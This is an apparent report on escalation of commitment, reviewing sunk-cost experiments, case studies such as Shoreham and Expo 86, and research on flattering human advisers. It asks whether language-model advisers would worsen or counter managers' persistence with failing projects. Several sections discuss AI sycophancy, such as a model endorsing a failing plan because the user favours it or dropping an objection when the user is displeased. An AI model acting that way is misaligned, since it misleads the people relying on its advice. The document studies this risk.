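# Will AI Advisers Amplify or Counteract Escalation of Commitment in Organizations?

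## Escalation of commitment and the adviser's place in it

Escalation of commitment is the tendency to continue or increase investment in a course of action after evidence that it is failing. For example, a company may keep promoting a product that customers have greeted with indifference, or a bank may lend more to a borrower who has stopped paying interest. Both examples come from *The escalation of commitment* (2010), a review chapter on situations in which trying to repair a loss can make it larger. Research on the subject goes back to an experiment that Barry Staw, an organizational psychologist, published in 1976.

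Managers who face such a decision can now consult an AI adviser, meaning a language model that gives advice while the person keeps the decision. The model's career doesn't depend on the project, so it might give a more detached assessment than a colleague would. However, language models tend to side with the person asking, which could bias their assessment.

Consulting AI advisers is already common. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, more than two thirds of whom used AI regularly, though for only 1.5 hours a week on average. *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) reports a survey of 5,002 workers who use AI, in which a third of managers and executives trusted it over their own judgment, compared with 16.3% of employees. These figures cover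 use and trust in general, and a manager who trusts a model to summarize a market may not trust it to advise on whether to continue a project.

*Knee deep in the big muddy* (Drummond, 2015) defines escalation as persistence "beyond an economically defensible point" and lists four conditions that a troubled project must meet to qualify: the organization has invested significant resources, feedback increasingly suggests that the project will miss important expectations, there is still a chance to quit or persist, and nobody knows what either choice will bring. This uncertainty causes most of the difficulty, since a firm that knew the outcome would have no dilemma.

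### When to continue and when to stop

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that has been spent and cannot be recovered. In 1985, the psychologists Arkes and Blumer gave the textbook view that sunk costs are irrelevant to current decisions. According to Drummond, a firm should persist with a project only if the marginal benefits of completing it are expected to outweigh the marginal costs.

Suppose a firm has spent $60 million on a project that needs $40 million more and will pay $100 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The firm should continue if the chance of success is above 40%, because the expected payoff is then greater than the remaining $40 million cost.

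| Chance of success | Expected payoff | Expected gain or loss from spending the last $40m | Expected result over the whole project if the firm continues | Result if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $30m | −$10m | −$70m | −$60m |
| 40% | $40m | 0 | −$60m | −$60m |
| 50% | $50m | +$10m | −$50m | −$60m |

The $60 million appears in both of the last two columns, so it cannot change which of them is better. The firm should stop at 30%, however painful the write-off, and continue at 50%. The second result is less intuitive because finishing brings the total cost to $100 million, exactly the payoff, so even a success would only return the firm's money. Nobody would start such a project, but having already spent $60 million, the firm expects to lose $50 million by finishing and is certain to lose $60 million by stopping.

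The chance of success needed to justify continuing also falls as the remaining cost shrinks. With only $10 million left to spend, a 10% chance would be enough. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground before protesters could challenge a plant's license, because no one in their right mind would stop it then. If the reason for not stopping is the money already spent, this is the fallacy they describe. But a nearly finished plant may also need little more money, which is a good reason to finish it. The two arguments sound much alike in a meeting, and an adviser has to tell them apart.

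### Why persistence is not always an error

In 1961, an oil crew that had drilled in the Libyan desert for seven years without success was ordered to stop and come home. The rig superintendent drilled another ten feet for luck and struck one of the world's largest oil fields. Drummond, who tells the story, adds that persistence would only have made matters worse if the wells had been dry. IESE Business School's *No, honoring sunk costs is not always irrational* (2025) describes a similar case, the Lisa, a $10,000 computer that Apple launched in 1983. The Lisa failed, but Apple used its graphical interface in the Macintosh a year later.

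Stories like these are poor evidence about the decisions, because people chose to tell them for how they ended. Suppose a hundred firms each face the example project at a 50% chance of success, and all continue. Together they spend another $4 billion and collect $5 billion. Fifty of the projects still fail, each after using $100 million in total, and each would look like a textbook case of escalation. At a 30% chance, the same firms spend $4 billion and collect only $3 billion, but thirty managers still gain a success and a reputation for nerve. The outcome of a single project is therefore weak evidence of whether continuing was right. That judgment has to rest on what the firm knew, or could readily have found out, when it decided.

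Michael Bowen, a management scholar, took this line of thought much further. *The Dynamics of the Escalation Phenomenon*, by Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues, sets out his argument that bad news shows a project is failing only if the decision maker already held a credible criterion to judge it by. Without one, an observer has no objective grounds for calling persistence an error. Their case is Expo 86, the Vancouver world's fair, whose projected cost rose from $78 million to $1.5 billion and whose estimated operating loss passed $300 million. Staw and his colleague Jerry Ross had treated the fair as a prototype of escalation. William Bennett, the provincial premier behind it, told Radzicki and colleagues that its original aims included tourism, international trade and lasting infrastructure, and judged by those aims, an operating loss might have been worth accepting.

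Bennett had every reason to remember the aims that way, and this is the problem with criteria that surface afterwards. Radzicki and colleagues also complain that the research never explained how a situation can be both failing and uncertain. The project in the running example, with its 30% chance of success, is both. It may yet succeed, but the firm should still stop. Part of the objection still holds, because someone has to estimate the 30%, and people can argue about both that estimate and the payoff. This is a good reason to have a stopping rule, a condition fixed in advance under which the firm ends or reviews the project.

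The simple rule also needs adjusting because it treats the last $40 million as one payment, when a firm can often spend a little and then reassess. Suppose that the first $5 million buys a trial that settles whether the product works, and that the chance of a good result is 30%. If the trial fails, the firm stops and loses the $5 million. If it succeeds, the firm spends the other $35 million to collect $100 million, a gain of $65 million before subtracting the cost of the trial. The expected value of the trial is 0.3 × 65 − 5, or $14.5 million. Paying for the trial would therefore be a good decision, even though committing the full $40 million at a 30% chance of success would be a mistake.

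Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value". *Sunk costs, uncertainty and market exit* (O'Brien and Folta, 2009) applies the idea to firms losing money in an industry. A firm that leaves and later wants to return must pay its entry costs again, so it can be rational to bear losses for a while if conditions may improve. Exit makes sense only once the expected losses exceed the value of the option to stay. In the paper's data on public corporations, uncertainty discouraged exit only where the sunk costs of entering and leaving were sizeable, as the theory predicts.

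O'Brien and Folta conclude that option value, rather than bias, should be the default explanation when firms delay leaving a market. That seems too generous. Uncertainty also gives managers more room to explain away bad news, so biased managers might produce much the same pattern. Even in the option argument, the original entry cost matters only because the firm may have to pay it again if it leaves and later returns. A manager who appeals to option value should be able to name what the firm expects to learn, by what date, and which result would end the project.

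*Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2010) gives other reasons why people may rationally respond to past spending, including the information it carries and its effect on reputation. A firm may profit from a reputation for finishing what it starts. A manager who persists to avoid blame may also be acting rationally, but at the firm's expense, and from the firm's point of view that is still escalation.

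Stopping also has costs and proceeds. If the firm in the example could sell its equipment for $10 million after abandoning the project, the dividing line would rise from 40% to 50%. If the firm instead had to pay $10 million in penalties, the line would fall to 30%. These sums can be large. Drummond reports that the consultancy Accenture faced possible charges of about £1 billion, later reduced to about £650 million, when it withdrew from an electronic records system for Britain's National Health Service.

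Firms can also quit too early. Drummond warns against treating an exhausted budget as a sign of failure, since it shows only that the firm has spent a certain amount. If the firm in the example had set aside $60 million at the outset, it would now have run out. At a 50% chance of success, stopping for that reason would give up an expected $10 million. An adviser that recommended stopping every troubled project would therefore also do harm.

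### How advice enters the decision

When a manager learns that a trial has failed or costs have doubled, they first interpret the news, perhaps as a passing setback, perhaps as a sign that the idea does not work. Then they ask for advice, weigh the answer and decide. This order matters because an AI adviser often learns about the project from the manager's own account, which already contains that interpretation.

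Suppose the project's records support a 30% chance of success. An adviser can influence the decision by supplying reasons to continue: the failed trial used an old prototype, the market is growing, the team has learned from its mistakes. Managers in trouble tend to find such reasons without help. Drummond describes them blaming the weather or the currency and looking for information that confirms what they already think. If a few fluent paragraphs raise the manager's estimate from 30% to 50%, the firm spends $40 million that it should have kept.

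An adviser can also supply information the manager has neglected, such as the record of comparable projects or the best other use of the $40 million. As an example of neglecting comparable projects, Drummond cites Tesco, the British supermarket chain, which assumed its American venture would turn a profit within two years when the industry standard was twenty. Neglected information can also favor continuing, as a forgotten penalty clause for cancellation would. A single answer can easily mix useful facts with flattering excuses.

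Sycophancy is a model's tendency to favor the user's stated view or plan more than the evidence warrants. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) cites a definition popular in the research literature, in which a sycophantic response aligns with the user's beliefs over the truth. That definition works well for questions with known answers but less well for projects whose outcome nobody knows yet. Two more recent accounts fit such projects better.

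*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) limits sycophancy to inappropriate agreement, where the model should have corrected or qualified what the user said. Omitting a relevant concern can count as much as open endorsement. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes three necessary conditions. The user gives a cue, such as a belief or a preference; the response shifts toward it; and the shift makes the reasoning worse, for instance by leaving a premise unexamined or an alternative unmentioned. Neither warmth alone nor honest agreement meets this test.

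A manager who writes "I'm convinced we should finish this" gives the model a cue about which answer they favor. If the evidence supports a 50% chance of success, a model that agrees is right. If it supports only 30%, and the model endorses the plan without mentioning the failed trial, the response is sycophantic. If the model recommends finishing at 30% to a manager who showed no leaning, it has made an ordinary mistake. Sycophancy can also lead a model to argue for dropping a sound project when the manager is tired of it and wants permission to stop.

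Li and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is hardest to draw in advisory settings, where no clear right answer exists. One way around this is to give a model the same facts with opposite leanings. If its recommendation changes with the leaning, the facts cannot explain the change.

### Assigned critics and real dissenters

Organizations had trouble with agreeable advice long before language models. One remedy was the assigned critic, a person or system whose job is to argue against a proposal regardless of its own view. In devil's advocacy, the critic attacks the plan without having to offer an alternative. Dialectical inquiry compares the plan with a counter-plan that starts from opposite assumptions. In the example project, a devil's advocate would ask why anyone believes in a 50% chance. Someone using dialectical inquiry might assume that the product will never work and plan to move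 its engineers elsewhere.

Dissent is authentic when it comes from someone who holds the opposing view, and contrived when someone argues that view because their role requires it. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) makes the same distinction between groups whose members really prefer different options and groups that use the devil's advocacy technique. Greitemeyer, Schultz-Hardt and Frey (2008) apply it to losing courses of action in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*.

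In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Schlitz asked Charlan Nemeth, who has written a book on dissent, why a dissenter's belief should make a difference if the arguments are the same. Nemeth answered that people cannot really argue with someone who is pretending, and that the jolt of meeting a sincere opposing belief makes them think again.

A model that criticizes a plan on instruction is a contrived dissenter. One that objects unprompted is harder to classify, because nobody assigned it the role, but whether language models hold views at all is disputed. On Nemeth's account, much may depend on whether the manager believes the objection is sincere. If the model withdraws it at the first sign of displeasure, without new evidence, the manager has little reason to believe that it was.

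## Why people and organizations keep funding failing projects

An adviser can counteract escalation only by addressing one of its causes. Since the 1970s, researchers have proposed several causes, which call for different advice. A manager who has misjudged a project's chances of success needs better figures, but one who is continuing it to protect their career may already have good figures.

### Staw's two-stage investment task

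In his 1976 experiment, Staw asked 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois to act as a financial officer in a fictitious company with falling profits. The task had two stages:

1. Participants read ten years of figures for the company's two divisions, Consumer Products and Industrial Products, and chose one to receive $10 million for research and development.
2. They saw the results for the following five years and divided another $20 million between the divisions in any way they liked.

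Some participants learned that the funded division had returned to profit while the other declined further. The rest learned the opposite. Staw measured commitment by how much of the $20 million participants gave to the division that had received the first $10 million.

He also varied who was responsible for the first decision. About half of the participants made both decisions, wrote their names on the case materials and briefly justified their first choice. The others made only the second decision, after reading that another officer had made the first. The task is simple enough to give to a language model, as Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) did in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*.

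*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 400 online participants. The table shows the average amount, out of $20 million, that each group allocated to the originally funded division.

| Experiment | Responsible, bad results | Responsible, good results | Not responsible, bad results | Not responsible, good results |
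|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staw | $13.0m | $9.2m | about $9.4m | about $8.4m |
| Dhanda and colleagues | $8.4m | $11.5m | $7.0m | $9.0m |

Staw's figures for responsible participants come from *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993), which gives them as percentages. The other two figures are estimates based on Staw's test statistics, as reported by Dhanda and colleagues, assuming the four groups were equal in size.

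In Staw's experiment, participants who had chosen a division themselves gave it nearly two thirds of the money after it did badly. Those who saw the same bad results but had not chosen the division gave it about $3.6 million less. After good results, the gap was only about $0.8 million. A general fondness for one's own choices would not fully explain this difference, because it should produce an equally large gap after good and bad results.

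Staw's explanation was self-justification, which means persisting with a decision to show oneself or others that it was right. A successful decision needs no defense, but after a failure, more money might bring about a recovery that would vindicate the original choice.

The experiment does not show that giving the weaker division $13 million was a mistake. Armstrong and colleagues point out that participants had too little information to tell which division would earn the higher return, so a reasonable person could have backed either. Research can also take years to pay off, so early losses may mean little. In one of their own versions of the task, 61% of participants said they would have liked more information. This objection doesn't undermine Staw's main comparison, though, because both groups lacked the same information and still decided differently.

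### Repeating the experiment

Dhanda and colleagues registered their plan before collecting data, which prevents researchers from choosing an analysis to suit the results. They found that responsibility still increased commitment, by 0.41 standard deviations compared with 0.49 in Staw's data. With an effect of 0.41, a randomly chosen responsible participant would show more commitment than a randomly chosen non-responsible one about 61 times in 100.

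The rest of Staw's pattern did not reappear. Participants gave more to divisions that had done well, the opposite of what Staw found, and responsibility no longer increased funding more after bad results than after good ones. Responsible participants gave their division $1.4 million more than the other group did after bad results, and $2.5 million more after good ones.

These results can be explained without self-justification. The responsible participants had studied the figures and picked the division they thought better, whereas many of those who inherited a choice would have picked the other one. The responsible group therefore probably had more confidence in its division from the start, and kept some of that confidence whatever the results. Staw's original data are harder to explain this way, but other researchers have struggled to reproduce them.

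Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in *Economics and Business Review* (2021), analyzed 365 people's responses to a Polish translation of the task. They found no effect of responsibility, and their participants also put more money into the division that was doing well. Unlike Staw, they did not ask participants to justify their first choice in writing, which may have weakened the sense of responsibility.

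Armstrong and colleagues had run into the same difficulty decades earlier. They changed the investment from research to advertising or product design and made every participant responsible for the first decision. Across seven comparisons, participants gave their original division an average of 54.1% of the money after bad results and about 55% after good ones. Armstrong and colleagues also describe an earlier study that used Staw's setting, in which 96 participants responsible for the first decision gave a failing project 46% of the money, far below the 64.8% Staw had found.

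Other studies more strongly support the idea that responsibility matters. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), an experiment with 257 undergraduates, found that responsibility and bad results both contribute to escalation, although escalation can occur without them. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan studied the question in a working organization and found conditional support for separating responsibility for a first decision from responsibility for later ones.

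On balance, people seem to favor projects they chose themselves, though not in every study. The evidence is much weaker for Staw's claim that people responsible for a project invest more after bad news than after good news. A manager's attachment may therefore begin well before the project is in trouble. It could bias the manager's whole description of the project to an adviser, including the parts that seem unrelated to the bad news.

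### Other explanations for persistence

Arkes and Blumer's 1985 experiments suggest that a dislike of waste is one reason people keep funding failing projects. In one experiment, participants imagined they had paid for two ski trips and then discovered both were on the same weekend. They expected to enjoy the cheaper trip more, but the other trip's higher price made them more likely to choose it. No investment had failed and neither trip would cost anything more, but skipping the expensive one would have felt more wasteful.

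Later evidence is mixed on whether people persist to avoid waste. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* repeated three studies that Arkes published in 1996 and reproduced the results of two. In one of those two, participants rated minimizing waste as the most important reason for their choice. However, *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* reports that people persisted more after investing effort even when the experiment ruled out waste as a motive.

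People in that research also persisted more when a partner had invested the effort. Self-justification is a poor explanation for this too, since they had no decision of their own to defend. If the same holds in firms, a manager who inherits a project may feel bound by what a predecessor spent on it.

Another explanation comes from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. It describes how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point, such as what they had before a project began. A loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases, and each additional dollar lost hurts a little less than the one before. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014) explain in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* how this can encourage escalation. Someone who has already lost a lot would feel little extra pain from losing more, but great relief at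 getting back to where they started.

In the earlier example, a firm has spent $60 million on a project and must pay another $40 million to finish it, for a possible $100 million payoff. Suppose, for illustration, that the pain of a loss grows with its square root. For a manager who counts from the start of the project, stopping means a certain loss of $60 million and a pain of √60, or about 7.7. Continuing means breaking even if the project succeeds, or losing $100 million if it fails, with a pain of 10. At a 30% chance of success, the expected pain of continuing is 0.7 × 10, or 7, so the manager continues although the firm should stop. The manager requires only about a 23% chance of success to continue, while the firm should require 40%.

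Now suppose the manager accepts that the $60 million is gone and counts from today. Stopping brings no further loss, while continuing brings either a gain of $60 million or a loss of $40 million. If a loss counts twice as much as an equal gain, the manager will continue only when the chance of success is above about 62%. At 50%, this manager would abandon a project that the firm should finish. The standard advice to forget money already spent is correct, but on this account it could also make some managers too cautious, unless the adviser works through the remaining costs and payoffs with them.

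People may also keep funding a project because it is nearly finished. A project that has used 90% of its budget is often close to completion, so an experiment that varies past spending may also vary how close people feel to the end. Roth and colleagues note that several researchers have raised this objection to work on sunk costs. They also cite a 1990 study by Howard Garland, in which people's willingness to spend more rose steadily with the share of the budget already used. Either attachment to past spending or a desire to finish could explain that result.

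The distinction affects what an adviser should say. If a manager wants to avoid wasting the money already spent, the adviser can explain that no decision will recover it. If the manager wants to finish the project for its own sake, that explanation won't address the motive, and the adviser would do better to ask whether anyone will want the finished product.

### Reputation

Managers may also persist because stopping would damage their reputation. In the example project, with a 30% chance of success, continuing costs the firm an expected $10 million. But if the manager's promotion depends only on whether the project succeeds, continuing gives the manager a 30% chance of promotion and stopping gives none. The manager can understand the odds perfectly and still persist, because the firm bears the financial loss if the project fails.

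In *Staying the Course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) tested whether people also reward persistence for its own sake. Participants read about a chief executive whose company had completed 90% of a product when a competitor launched a better one. Some read that the executive finished the product anyway, and others that the executive stopped work on it. In earlier experiments, people had overwhelmingly declined to fund a nearly identical product when no money had yet been spent on it.

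The 429 participants rated the executive who persisted about 0.4 standard deviations higher on both integrity and benevolence. The difference in perceived ability was less than half as large and could have been due to chance. Participants apparently saw the executive as someone who kept their word, but did not think much better of the executive's judgment.

A second experiment tested these opinions with real money. Its 602 participants could send some of their own money to a partner, knowing that the amount would triple and that the partner would decide how much to return. They sent 60% on average to partners who had supposedly persisted with the product and 47% to partners who had supposedly stopped. In a third experiment, people who chose to persist were in fact slightly more generous, returning 35% of the money compared with 31%. The sums were small and the participants were strangers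 online, so the experiments cannot show how a board would treat a manager. They suggest, however, that a manager who rightly decides to stop a project may lose some trust.

Dorison and colleagues found that their 1,589 participants persisted no more when someone was watching, as they might if they were trying to impress others. They suggest that people may already have absorbed how others would judge them. In the waste-free experiments mentioned earlier, however, people persisted more when they believed that their partner could see their decisions, although the researchers had not predicted this result.

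This disagreement matters for AI advisers because a manager can consult one in private. Privacy might help the manager think more freely if an audience causes the problem. But if Dorison and colleagues are right, the manager still imagines an audience while consulting the AI.

### How large the effect is

*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) combines the results of earlier studies in a meta-analysis to examine what determines escalation and how well competing theories explain it. Dorison and colleagues conclude from it that several distinct factors contribute, including concern for reputation. A single piece of advice is therefore unlikely to work for every manager.

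Roth and colleagues combined 98 estimates of the sunk-cost effect from research published between 1976 and 2013. They separated two kinds of decision that earlier work had often mixed together. In a utilization decision, someone must choose whether to use something they have already paid for, as with the ski trips. In a progress decision, someone must choose whether to put more money into an unfinished project, as a manager facing escalation must. Roth and colleagues found clear evidence of a sunk-cost effect overall, but its size depended on the kind of decision.

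They also found that the effect was particularly strong among students and young people. Many experiments use students, so their results may overstate how strongly an experienced manager would react. But experience is not a reliable defense, since familiarity with economic decisions, such as training in economics, did not reduce the effect in the combined data. Individual studies disagree. In one that Roth and colleagues cite, decision makers who knew the specific context showed no sunk-cost effect. Knowing the industry may help more than training in economics, but a few studies are not enough to establish that.

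A careful recent test found a much smaller sunk-cost effect than textbook examples suggest. *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski, 2025), a University of Warwick working paper, reports an online experiment with 1,806 participants. They bought a ticket to a paid task, counting zeros in a sequence, before they knew whether the ticket would cost $0.50, $1.50 or $2.50. The price did not change what they could earn by continuing, so it should not have affected how long they continued.

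Raising the price by $2 lengthened play by 1.1 minutes, or 0.09 standard deviations, on a task that lasted 13.8 minutes on average. A randomly chosen person who had paid the high price would have played longer than a randomly chosen person who had paid the low price only about 53 times in 100. The difference was borderline statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.054 in a test for an effect in only one direction.

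The design also removed a weakness in Arkes and Blumer's best-known field experiment, in which randomly chosen buyers of theater season tickets received a discount and then attended fewer plays than those who paid full price. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues object that buyers may have taken a higher price as a sign of better plays. In their own experiment, participants knew the possible prices in advance, so they could not infer anything about the task from the price they drew.

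A follow-up experiment on YouTube varied how long viewers had to wait before skipping an advertisement. If investing time makes people persist, a longer wait should have led them to watch more of the video. Across 11,328 videos, the longer wait had no overall effect on viewing time, partly because more people left before the video began.

These results should lead us to expect a smaller effect from sunk costs in general, but they are weaker evidence about managers. The experiments tested whether people use something more because they paid more for it. Nobody in the counting task had chosen a project, defended it to colleagues or received bad news about it. A manager deciding whether to rescue a project also feels other pressures, which may be stronger.

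Experiments with real stakes have also produced conflicting results. Roth and colleagues describe a computer treasure hunt in which players paid to sail to islands and then decided how long to keep digging. Most ignored what the voyage had cost them. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) let people earn a lottery ticket by working, then offered to exchange it for a plainly better one. About 23% kept the worse ticket. People's tendency to overvalue things because they own them explained only about a third of the effect.

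Białek and colleagues mention a study in which the same participants showed a sunk-cost effect in hypothetical scenarios and the reverse effect when they had to act. Organizations should therefore be wary of using questionnaires to identify people prone to escalation, or to test whether an AI adviser has corrected this tendency.

### What organizations add

Most of these experiments involve one person making one decision. Dorison and colleagues quote Sleesman and colleagues' conclusion that researchers emphasized project and psychological causes "at the expense of social and structural factors." Staw and Jerry Ross sorted the causes of escalation into these four groups in the 1980s.

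Project causes are features of the venture itself, such as a long wait for returns or a high cost of closing down. Psychological causes include self-justification and the tendency to explain away bad news. Social causes come from other people, such as rivals who would exploit an admission of failure or colleagues who admire leaders for holding firm. Organizational causes develop as a company builds departments, alliances and budgets around a project, so that stopping it would hurt many people who had no part in the original decision.

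The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, New York, which Ross and Staw examined in a 1993 case study, shows how much these later pressures can matter. The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) announced the plant in the mid-1960s. It expected the plant to cost $65 million to $75 million and to be running by 1973, but construction only began that year. LILCO had meanwhile decided on a larger reactor, and federal regulators later demanded design changes. By the end of the 1970s, the cost was approaching $2 billion.

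After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, federal regulators tightened the rules on emergency planning. A workable evacuation plan needed the help of state and local governments. In February 1983, the legislature of Suffolk County, New York, where the Shoreham nuclear plant stood, declared that a safe evacuation was impossible. Governor Mario Cuomo sided with the county.

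LILCO finished the plant in 1984 and later ran it at low power for tests. In 1989, it agreed with the state to close the plant, which had by then cost $5 billion to $6 billion and had never entered commercial service. Customers paid most of the bill through their electricity rates.

The early overruns fit the project causes well. Large plants take years to build, and each delay could look like the final one. A manager in 1975 could reasonably have believed that demand for electricity would eventually justify the expense. Outsiders have a much harder time judging how far self-justification influenced LILCO's executives, because someone who wants to defend a past decision may make the same arguments as someone who honestly expects it to succeed.

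The organizational pressure is easier to see. A regulated utility can usually charge its customers for a plant that produces power, but its shareholders may have to absorb the cost of one it abandons. As spending on Shoreham grew, so did the loss LILCO would have to admit if it stopped, until the project threatened the company itself. The money already spent was a sunk cost in the economic sense, but whether LILCO could recover it from customers depended on what the company did next, so it was legitimate to consider recovery when deciding whether to continue.

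LILCO's managers had clear warnings. They could see the rising cost estimates, and the county and the governor had publicly refused to cooperate. By 1983, LILCO had built most of the plant, so reminding its managers to ignore past spending would have done very little to settle whether they should continue. They needed realistic estimates of the chance that the plant would ever open and the cost of each further year of waiting. An adviser could have helped with both, but the managers might still have preferred a small chance of saving the project to certain and immediate losses.

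Unlike the Shoreham power plant, Expo 86, the Vancouver world's fair, had a fixed opening date. It opened and closed within six months, so its organizers could not wait year after year for conditions to improve. Its supporters could also weigh its wider aims, such as tourism, against its losses. Shoreham had no comparable benefit, because it failed at its main purpose, selling power.

*A Return to the Dynamics of Escalation and Withdrawal Behavior* (Bowen and Radzicki, 1991) describes a computer simulation, based on Expo 86, of how commitment develops. The same model could produce success, escalation or withdrawal, depending on how feedback from the project and decision makers' interpretation of it influenced each other. If real projects behave this way, a doubt has more influence if an adviser raises it early, when it can change how managers interpret the next results, than years later,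 when they have based many decisions on their earlier interpretation.

### Which causes advice can reach

Advice can most directly change a manager's beliefs about the project, by supplying facts the manager has neglected. An adviser can also help the manager distinguish the desire to finish the project from the value of the finished product. This should help most when the manager has made an honest mistake and is free to act on better information.

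Self-justification is harder for an AI adviser to counteract, because a manager who needs to have been right has a reason to reject its estimate of the project's chances. The adviser could make stopping easier to accept by explaining that the first decision was sensible at the time and that the odds have since changed. This may well be true, and it lets the manager stop without admitting a mistake. But an adviser that is good at making people feel better about past decisions can just as easily help them justify further spending.

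The adviser may also lack the information needed to recognize the cause. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found in experiments with innovation managers that an earlier failure affected escalation on the next project, and that the effect depended on whether the manager had persisted too long or given up too soon. Few managers would think to mention that history when asking for advice about a budget.

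An AI adviser has little power over the rewards for persisting. It can draft a convincing explanation of why the project should end, which may limit the damage to the manager's reputation, but it cannot make the board reward the decision. Only the employer can provide incentives that do not punish people for changing course, which Ahiaga-Dagbui and Smith (2014) recommend in a paper on construction cost overruns.

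The same limit applies to contracts, cancellation penalties and political alliances. An adviser can calculate what they cost and warn a firm before it commits to them. Once they are in place, someone with authority has to renegotiate them or accept the loss, and the manager who asked for the advice may not have that authority.

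## What agreeable human advisers do to leaders

Advice can correct a manager's beliefs only if the adviser is willing to disappoint the manager, and human advisers often are not. Research on leaders whose advisers avoid disappointing them is the closest precedent for an AI adviser that tends to agree. It also includes records of what real companies did in the years that followed, which research on AI advice still lacks.

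### Flattery and strategic change

*Set up for a Fall* (Park, Westphal and Stern, 2011) studied 451 chief executives of American public companies with sales above $100 million. In January 2001, the researchers surveyed the executives, as well as outside directors and top managers who dealt with them. Of these directors and managers, 3,135 replied, and most worked at other companies.

On average, the colleagues reported that in the past year they had praised the executive's strategic insight in a slightly exaggerated way 3.64 times and overstated their agreement on a strategic issue 3.31 times. The executives' own counts of compliments from the same people matched closely, which suggests that the colleagues' reports of flattery were reliable. Executives received the most flattery when they had much higher social status than the people around them, based on factors such as board seats and elite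 degrees.

Park and coauthors asked the executives to rate their own strategic judgment and leadership against those of other chief executives, from "well below average" to "perhaps the best". The executives' colleagues rated them on the same scale, and the gap between the two ratings served as the measure of overconfidence. The researchers then tracked changes in each company's strategy over two years, including its spending on advertising, research and plant, its debt, and the range of markets it served.

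Executives who received more flattery overrated themselves more. When their companies did worse than competitors, those who overrated themselves changed strategy less, and companies that changed less later performed worse. The simple correlations are modest, at 0.24 between flattery and overrating and −0.29 between flattery and strategic change. Flattery on its own therefore accounts for about 8% of the variation in how much companies changed.

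A supplementary analysis examined whether boards dismissed these executives. At poorly performing companies, flattery one standard deviation above the average raised the likelihood of dismissal by 64% in relative terms, so a 10% chance would become about 16%. This result deserves less weight than the finding on strategy because it comes at the end of a long chain of estimates, from flattery to overconfidence, unchanged strategy, poor results and dismissal.

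Flattered executives received negative information from their colleagues about performance, competitors and the execution of strategy as often as other executives did. Flattery apparently changed how they interpreted it. An adviser's praise for a manager's judgment could therefore encourage the manager to persist, even if the adviser reports every fact correctly.

Park and colleagues interviewed a manager who had told a chief executive he had done a nice job leading his company through a rough patch. The manager did not mention that industry conditions had improved at the same time, which could have been the main reason for the recovery. Nothing in the compliment was false, but it gave the executive a reason to trust his strategy the next time results were poor.

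Park and colleagues cite evidence that people readily recognize flattery of others but are less suspicious of flattery aimed at themselves. People who are flattered also search their memories for past successes that confirm the compliment. The source of praise seems to matter too. Favorable press coverage had no separate effect on strategic change once the researchers accounted for colleagues' flattery, perhaps because executives respect their peers' opinions more than journalists'.

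The study was observational, so some other difference between the executives could explain part of the pattern. For example, people who already think highly of themselves may attract more praise. The results held when Park and colleagues adjusted for a measure of narcissism and, for 313 executives, for how much they had overrated themselves earlier. A bigger limitation for this report is that changing a company's strategy is not the same as ending a failing project, and a company may have good reasons to keep its strategy. Still, the study links praise to slower changes of course after poor results in real companies over several years.

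### Turning to friends when results are poor

Leaders also influence the advice they get by choosing whom to ask. For *Getting by with the Advice of Their Friends* (2003), McDonald and Westphal surveyed the chief executives of 241 large companies in 1999. The executives named the managers at other firms whom they had asked for strategic advice in the past year, and said whether each was a friend or an acquaintance. They had asked for such advice about nine times on average, and 74% of these conversations were with friends.

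Executives of poorly performing companies sought more advice from friends and less from other people. They also turned more to executives in their own industry and less to those in other industries. They did not generally seek more or less advice overall.

The more advice executives took from friends, the less their companies changed their range of products and countries over the following two years. Companies changed more when their executives took more advice from people who were not friends. Among companies already performing poorly, those whose executives relied more on friends performed worse three or four years later, though not after one or two years. McDonald and Westphal attribute the delay to the time it takes for advice to affect decisions and for decisions to affect results.

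McDonald and Westphal argue that friends tend to hold similar beliefs about strategy, so they can honestly affirm each other's decisions. A chief executive who consults five like-minded friends may believe that five people have checked the strategy, when all five started from the same assumptions.

Companies can influence this habit. A follow-up paper, *Getting Them To Think Outside The Circle* (McDonald, Khanna and Westphal, 2008), links corporate governance to the advice that chief executives seek and, through that advice, to company performance. According to a review of research on the subject, described by Cambridge Judge Business School, leaders who wait until times are desperate to gather advisers with varied perspectives may be too late.

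### Why a sensible adviser learns to agree

Agreeable advice can come from vain bosses and timid staff. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, argues that it can also come from how a firm judges its employees' work, even when the firm wants the truth.

Suppose a firm hires an analyst to investigate a project but has no objective way to check the analysis. The manager has also formed an impression of the project. If both have investigated competently, their conclusions should be fairly close, so the manager can reasonably take agreement as a sign that the analyst did the work. But an analyst who understands this has a reason to guess the manager's opinion and shift the reported conclusions toward it.

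Stronger rewards make the problem worse, because they raise the value of a good evaluation. Prendergast shows that a firm may do better without incentive pay, accepting less effort in return for more honesty. Monitoring supervisors' decisions directly does not necessarily solve the problem either. Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, list the creation of yes men among its drawbacks.

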